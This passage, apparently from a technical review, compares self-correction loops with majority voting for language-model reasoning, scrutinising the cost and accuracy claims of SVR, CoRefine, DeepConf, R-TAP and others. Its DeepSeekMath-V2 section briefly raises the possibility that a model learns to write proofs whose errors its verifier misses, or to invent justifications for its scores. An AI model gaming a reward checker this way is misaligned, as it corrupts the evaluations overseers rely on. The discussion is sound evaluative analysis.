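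They would match if the model almost never wrote Incorrect and nearly every Correct verdict ended the loop. If the model had correctly marked even one of the AIME26 answers at the ten-cycle limit as Incorrect, the verdict accuracy would have been 36.8%. So the answers that the loop sent back seem to have had either an Unsure verdict or no verdict. SVR's reward gives the model almost no reason to write Unsure, so it is more likely that most of these outputs ended before the self-check.

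Chen and colleagues say they computed verdict accuracy over every cycle. If they used only the last answer to each question, the argument applies only to answers at the ten-cycle limit. But the argument also fits the earlier finding that changing the confidence threshold hardly affected when the loop stopped. A threshold makes little difference if the model approves nearly every output it finishes.

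On this reading, SVR usually runs another cycle because a self-check is missing, not because confidence is low. The gains are still useful to anyone who must work with short outputs, but they are weaker evidence on whether a model can correct its reasoning. The clearest repairs of complete answers come from GSM8K, where the loop rarely runs a second cycle.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how much short token limits can reduce accuracy. Their DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 37.8% with a limit of 2,000 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000. They made the model answer when it reached the limit, so cutting it off without an answer could reduce accuracy even more. SVR's limits for competition mathematics, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, fall in the same range, although its model is much smaller.

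The Countdown baselines also suggest a problem. Chen and colleagues trained two single-answer methods with up to 2,048 tokens per output, but appear to have tested them with the 800-token limit they used for SVR. One of the two, a relative of GRPO called GSPO, scored 0.219 on Countdown, compared with 0.529 for the original model. The shorter limit may have cut off outputs before they reached an answer, which would explain the drop, though Chen and colleagues don't give a reason for it.

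A better control would let the one-cycle version use as many tokens in one output as the loop uses across all its cycles. On AIME26 the loop averages 23,839 tokens per problem, nearly eight times the limit for a single output. If one long attempt matched the loop's score, the later cycles would mostly have been making up for that limit.

### A larger model that revises its proofs

SVR's results come from a model with two billion parameters. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger DeepSeek model to write and assess mathematical proofs. After each proof, the model analyzes the proof's flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the score is below 1, the model receives its previous output, including the analysis, and tries again.

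The model was poor at this to begin with. When Shao and colleagues had it write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. They then used it to reward the model for both the proof and the self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

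Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the model's own score agrees with the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. If the format is correct, a perfect proof that the model scores as perfect gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately and 0 if the model scores it as perfect. This rewards the model for admitting errors, but much less than for getting the proof right.

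The requirement that the flaws be real matters because a verifier rewarded only for its scores can give a bad proof the right score and invent the reason. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check the criticisms, and by that model's assessment, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. SVR's reward depends on the verdict and the confidence, but not on the reasons for them.

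One test of revision used 32 separate series of attempts on each of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The maximum number of attempts in a series varied from one to eight. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the model got more attempts. The same trained model wrote both the first and later proofs, so neither extra training nor better first attempts can explain the improvement.

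This result is better evidence for self-correction than anything in the R-TAP results, and the setting is close to this loop because the model's own score decides whether it continues. The scores were also informative, since for each problem the proof that the model scored highest among the 32 was considerably better than the average one.

The main weakness is that Shao and colleagues measured these gains with their own verifier, which had also supplied the reward in training. If the model had learned to write proofs whose errors the verifier misses, its scores would rise more than the quality of its proofs. They also show the gains only in a graph.

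Mathematicians did grade the proofs from a more intensive version, in which the same model both wrote and checked them. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. But this version started from 64 proofs per problem and wrote up to 512 revisions in each of up to 16 rounds. We can't attribute its success to repair alone, since it also had many proofs to choose from.

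Extra space helps here too, because the model can use it to fix errors it has already found. Shao and colleagues explain that a hard proof often doesn't fit into one attempt, even with a limit of 128,000 tokens. In these cases the model may identify its proof as invalid but have no space left to fix it. The next attempt includes the previous proof and a list of its flaws, so the model doesn't have to start over, as SVR does after an unfinished output.

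### When longer reasoning does damage

Larger models can also make their answers worse by reasoning for too long. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) was an early account of this "overthinking", which it described mainly as a waste of tokens. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites later evidence that models write too much on simple problems and reason too little on hard ones, and that more reasoning can lower accuracy.

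Zhou and colleagues measured where the decline begins. They varied the length of a single chain of reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on 60 AIME problems and on GPQA's science questions.

| Tokens | R1-32B, AIME (%) | s1-32B, AIME (%) | R1-32B, GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
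| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |

Most of the benefit of longer reasoning comes early, and accuracy then levels off and falls slightly. On GPQA, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens. The best length also depends on difficulty. On MATH500, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest, which supports varying the amount of reasoning.

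The decline is small. For R1-32B on AIME, 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. The drop on GPQA from the peak is about five questions out of 198. Zhou and colleagues report a much larger effect in their counts of individual changes, with 79 from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right after 12,000 tokens. But a net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems is impossible if accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the accuracy figures are a safer guide.

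Avoiding overthinking could explain a little of R-TAP's improvement, because the original Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged more tokens than the length at which R1-32B did best. But judging by the size of the decline here, that would add a point or two at most, and R-TAP gained 6.1.

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer. In 54 of them, it explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it had "overcounted" and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused.

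These are single answers made longer, not separate cycles, and the added "Wait" made the model continue regardless of its confidence. Reconsidering also seems to lower accuracy without the added "Wait". Among 312 responses that went beyond 8,000 tokens on their own, those in which the model reconsidered were about 12% less accurate than the rest. That gap probably overstates the harm, because models have more reason to reconsider on hard problems.

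Hesitation words such as "wait" and "actually" had a correlation of 0.71 with changes from right to wrong, so there is some basis for counting "Oops" as a sign of trouble. The correlation was higher for the number of times the answer changed (0.78) and lower for a fall in confidence (0.63). These correlations rest on the same doubtful counts of changes. If this ranking is right, a loop should track whether its answer is changing as well as how confident the model is, which the recommended version of CoRefine can't do.

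## Is a loop better than independent attempts at the same cost?

Any second attempt has some chance of being right, even if the model never sees the first. A loop therefore has to beat fresh attempts that use as many tokens. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of a set of programming tasks on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing it the failed program and the test results, it solved 68.8%. With eight retries from the original prompt alone, however, it solved 74.9% and used half as many tokens.

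Let $s$ be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds on a question the model has just got wrong. Showing the model its earlier answer helps only if the repair rate $r$ is higher than $s$. In that experiment, tests identified the programs that worked. Without tests, someone with several fresh attempts needs another way to choose among them, usually a vote.

### Majority voting and DeepConf

Majority voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over many samples will nearly always pick the right answer. If the model still gives the right answer 40% of the time but gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will nearly always pick that wrong answer. Extra samples only make the most common answer more certain to win, so accuracy levels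 off.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which drops the least confident attempts and weights the remaining votes:

$$V(a) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept}} C_t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer}(t)=a]$$

Here $C_t$ is the confidence of attempt $t$, and the answer with the highest $V(a)$ wins. The confidence comes from the same token measure that CoRefine uses. One version averages it over the last 2,048 tokens. These are the results on the February 2025 HMMT problems with 512 attempts per problem:

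| Model | One attempt (%) | Plain vote (%) | DeepConf, keeping 90% (%) | DeepConf, keeping 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Keeping most of the attempts hardly changed the result. Keeping only the most confident tenth raised one model's score by 14 points but lowered another's by 4, because the second model was confident in some of its wrong answers. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that filtering by confidence barely changed votes over 128 attempts unless the filter was very strict.

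DeepConf can also save tokens. It completes 16 attempts, sets a confidence cut-off from them, and abandons any later attempt whose confidence falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the strict filter, this used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 full attempts on the four mathematics contests.

### SVR against a vote

Chen and colleagues compared SVR with votes among answers from a model that they had trained with ordinary GRPO.

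| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 votes | 0.504 | 5.36 |
| 5 votes | 0.529 | 8.80 |
| 10 votes | 0.564 | 17.50 |
| SVR | 0.563 | 8.56 |

Using nearly the same number of tokens, SVR beats a vote among five independent attempts by 3.4 points, and it matches a vote among ten with half the tokens. Even the worst of SVR's three training runs beat the five-attempt vote. This is the best evidence that a confidence-guided loop can do better than independent attempts when both use about the same number of tokens.

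But the votes came from a weaker model. The GRPO model scores 0.427 with one answer, while SVR's one-cycle version scores 0.471. Voting over five answers raised the GRPO model's score by 10.2 points. The same gain would bring the one-cycle version to 0.573, which is higher than the loop's score. The one-cycle version might well gain less from voting, but Chen and colleagues don't report that test.

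The vote also used the same number of attempts on every question, while SVR generally ran more cycles on harder ones. This flexibility may explain part of SVR's advantage, and a vote can have it too if sampling stops once the answers agree.

### CoRefine's 190-fold saving

Jin and colleagues claim that CoRefine reduces tokens 190-fold compared with voting over 512 attempts. They get this figure by dividing 512 by CoRefine's average of 2.7 cycles, so it measures the reduction in attempts, not tokens. Their token counts give savings of 62-fold to 286-fold, depending on the model and contest.

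The larger problem is that the 512-vote baseline uses more votes than it needs. The table shows average accuracy over four contests of 30 problems each. PaCoRe-8B, a third model, has better-calibrated token confidence. The last column is CoRefine's token use divided by the average length of one attempt in the 20-vote runs.

| Model | CoRefine (%) | 20 votes (%) | DeepConf, 20 attempts (%) | 512 votes (%) | CoRefine's cost in attempts |
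|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.2 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 3.2 |
| PaCoRe-8B | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 12.0 |

With DeepSeek and Qwen, 20 votes did as well as 512 or better, so a smaller vote alone would save most of the tokens that 512 votes use. CoRefine used 3.7 times fewer tokens than 20 votes with DeepSeek, 6.3 times fewer with Qwen and 1.7 times fewer with PaCoRe. PaCoRe did benefit from 512 votes, which scored 3.3 points higher than CoRefine.

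Jin and colleagues say the budgets in the 20-vote comparison are similar, but CoRefine used far fewer tokens. With the same number of tokens as CoRefine, DeepSeek would get about five votes, Qwen three and PaCoRe twelve, and the paper doesn't report results for any of these. CoRefine may well beat voting with so few votes, but nobody has shown that it does.

Some of the token counts also look wrong. For Qwen on AIME 2024, CoRefine's total equals about one attempt per problem, yet accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.3%. CoRefine Tree begins with four complete attempts per problem, but its total for the same contest equals only 1.9 attempts per problem. The counts for 512 votes are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, so the savings against 512 votes appear to be calculated from two separate sets of runs.

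### What 30 problems can show

CoRefine compared best with voting on HMMT, a mathematics contest, where it scored 81.3% with DeepSeek and voting over 20 attempts scored 72.6%. DeepConf, which uses confidence in its vote, did just as well as CoRefine there, scoring 82.0% with 20 attempts, but it used about twice as many tokens. CoRefine compared worst with voting on BRUMO25, another mathematics contest, where it scored 86.7% and voting over 20 attempts scored 91.3%.

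On 30 problems, the 8.7-point lead amounts to 2.6 problems and the 4.6-point deficit to 1.4. Jin and colleagues regard differences of at least 6.6 points as meaningful because scores varied little over five runs. But those runs all used the same problems, so they reflect variation in the model's sampled answers but not in the choice of problems. If a method can solve 80% of problems of a given kind, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Testing both methods on the same problems removes some, but not all, of that uncertainty.

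With DeepSeek, CoRefine beats 20 votes by 0.9 points over all 120 problems, or about one problem. The deficit on BRUMO25 is a little more convincing than its size suggests, because all three models scored at least 4 points lower there with CoRefine than with voting.

### Tokens and waiting time

A loop can save many tokens, but it saves little time because each cycle has to finish before the next begins, and the user waits for all of them. Independent attempts can run in parallel, so a user who asks one question waits only as long as the slowest attempt takes, even if there are 20.

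| Model | Tokens saved against 20 votes | Time saved against 20 votes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 73% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 6% |

These figures combine the four contests. In two of the eight pairings of model and contest, CoRefine took longer than the vote. With Qwen on HMMT, it took 20.4 hours, compared with 15.1 for the vote, despite using 62% fewer tokens. The 63% time saving that Jin and colleagues highlight is for CoRefine Tree, which runs attempts in parallel, while plain CoRefine saved at most 43%.

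Whether to compare the methods by tokens or by time depends on the user. On a busy server, other people's requests can fill the capacity that a loop leaves idle, so tokens are a reasonable measure of the resources used. Someone waiting for a reply cares about time. Reading a token also takes fewer resources than writing one, because a model can read an earlier attempt in parallel but has to write a new one token by token. Chen and colleagues count both equally, which probably overstates the resources that SVR's prompts use.

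### R-TAP under a shared token limit

Lee and colleagues compared R-TAP with four other methods on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, limiting each method to 32,768 output tokens. The other methods included Self-Consistency, which uses majority voting, and Self-Verification, in which the model checks its own answers.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per output |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 14,510 |
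| Self-Refine | 71.2 | 13,891 |
| Reflexion | 71.5 | 15,230 |
| Self-Consistency | 71.9 | 16,013 |
| Self-Verification | 72.8 | 14,890 |
| R-TAP | 75.8 | 4,379 |

Although the methods shared the same limit, R-TAP used less than a third as many tokens as any other method and had the highest accuracy. That is a large practical advantage for someone choosing a model to run.

The comparison is weaker evidence on whether looping beats voting. The Self-Consistency row has only 10% more tokens than a single answer from the original model, which isn't enough for a vote among full-length attempts. Either the attempts were much shorter than usual, or the figure covers only one of them. Lee and colleagues don't give the number of votes in that row. They also list 45 to 58 hours of training for the four other methods, which normally need none, and don't explain what they trained. It would be more useful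 to compare R-TAP with a model that has the same training data, uses one cycle per answer, and votes using as many total tokens as R-TAP.

They also held votes among the trained R-TAP model's answers, but 18 votes raised its average only from 75.8% to 76.3%. If that is correct, the model gives almost the same answers every time, including the wrong ones. On HMMT, R-TAP's score rose from 60.3% to 60.8%, while DeepSeek-8B's rose from 58.0% to 72.6% with 20 votes.

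One explanation is that R-TAP taught the model to immediately give the answer that the original model would have reached by voting. That would be valuable, because a single answer takes much less compute than a vote, but it would not be error correction. A full vote by the original model would test this. If the vote scored close to 76%, most of R-TAP's gain would be available without a loop.

The voting figures are hard to believe, though. Scores on all five benchmarks rise by exactly 0.2 points with three votes, 0.3 with five and 0.5 with 18. The image-and-text model's five scores also rise by equal amounts. Separate measurements on tests of mathematics, science and programming would almost never agree to a tenth of a point each time, so these results are weak evidence.

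### Spending confidence on fresh attempts

A low confidence score can also trigger another independent attempt instead of a revision. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach in two parts. One part, Correctness and Confidence Calibration Reinforcement Learning (C3RL), trains a model to write an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10. It rewards right answers, as well as confidence above 5 when the answer is right and 5 or below when it is wrong. A further term penalises mistakes on questions that the original model always got right, so that the model doesn't learn to give wrong answers with low confidence, and gives a bonus for solving questions that the original model always got wrong.

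Confidence-based Adaptive Test Time Scaling (CAS) then decides how many answers to sample. It divides each confidence by 10 and adds up the values behind each answer. If $c_1$ is the total for the leading answer and $c_2$ the total for the runner-up, sampling stops when

$$\frac{\int_0^{0.5} x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1} x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}$$

reaches a set threshold. When every answer so far agrees, this equals $1-0.5^{\,c_1+1}$. One answer with a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.73, the same as three matching answers at 0.3. A second matching answer at 0.9 raises it to 0.86.

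Yang and colleagues measured the average number of attempts CAS needed to match the accuracy of 64 votes. They also tested Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method that applies the same rule to plain vote counts.

| Questions | Plain vote | Adaptive-Consistency | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text questions | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Questions with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

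Most of the saving comes from stopping when answers agree, which requires no confidence score. Using confidence as well cuts the remaining computation by a fifth on familiar questions and by more than half on the others. The main reported saving, 12.33-fold, has the same weakness as CoRefine's, because far fewer than 64 votes might have reached the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds to match that accuracy, and they acknowledge that CAS has little advantage over Adaptive-Consistency below eight attempts.

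The extra attempts went to the questions where more votes improved accuracy. On text questions where CAS stopped within four attempts, using 64 votes changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On the other text questions, it raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%.

CAS achieved this with fairly poor confidence scores. C3RL's AUROC averaged 0.70 on text benchmarks and 0.64 on those with images, close to SVR's 0.66. Such scores do less harm to fresh sampling than to revision. If a right answer gets a low score, CAS samples another answer but still counts the right one in its tally, whereas in SVR or CoRefine the next cycle replaces it.

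Chen and colleagues cite C3RL and CAS as the work closest to theirs but didn't test SVR against them. Adaptive voting would only have to halve the compute used by ten votes to match SVR. That seems achievable, although there is less to save with ten votes than with 64.

### When an earlier attempt helps and when it anchors

Sharma and Chopra (2025) make the strongest claim for revision in *The Sequential Edge*. They gave five models either several independent attempts or the same number of successive steps, each building on the last, with the same total token limit. The successive steps did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. On AIME 2025, a version of Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% by voting among six independent attempts.

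*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models Sharma and Chopra tested. The model's accuracy fell gradually as it revised its answers but rose steadily with voting.

Output limits probably explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and Chopra allowed 4,096 tokens per attempt, too few to finish many AIME problems. A successive attempt can continue unfinished reasoning, while an independent attempt has to start again under the same limit. This would also explain why, with six attempts, the advantage of successive attempts over independent ones averaged 22 points on AIME but only 4 on GPQA's science questions.

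A finished draft that is wrong has a different effect. Cheng and colleagues put one such draft in the prompt, told the model to verify it, and had the model solve the problem. They used only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The two columns roughly correspond to $s$ and $r$ on 13 AIME 2025 problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | Fresh attempt (%) | With a wrong draft in view (%) |
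|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |

Every model did better without the draft, and the weaker ones did much better. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the harm. In a puzzle where the experimenters could compare the structure of solutions, new answers still resembled the rejected draft. When the Nemotron models correctly judged a draft to be wrong, they were about as accurate as on a fresh attempt, or more accurate, but GPT-OSS-20B was still far less accurate than on its own fresh attempts.

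The harm from seeing a failed attempt seems to shrink as models improve. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, seeing a failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This doesn't show that stronger models benefit from a loop, and *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that self-refinement helped mainly models of middling ability, with small gains for the tokens used.

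Revision can beat independent attempts when a model is good at finding its errors. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to judge programs, then to write and revise them. By the end of the judging stage, about 89% of the programs it approved were correct, compared with about 65% of the answers on which SVR stopped early. Each judgment took about 10,000 tokens, more than SVR uses on average for an entire loop. With 160,000 tokens per problem, the model solved about 49% of a set of hard competition problems by revising programs and about 45% by writing independent ones.

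Revision also suits programs because two correct programs rarely look alike, which makes a simple vote impossible. Even for programs, the best results came from combining revision with independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 independent series of up to 16 rounds each and returned the program with the most approving judgments. They broke ties in favor of earlier rounds, because a mistaken judgment can lead the model to spoil a correct program. For mathematics, a model can instead read several independent attempts and write a new answer. *Learning to Refine* (2025) compared this method with a vote over the same attempts and found that models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to gain more from it than smaller models did.
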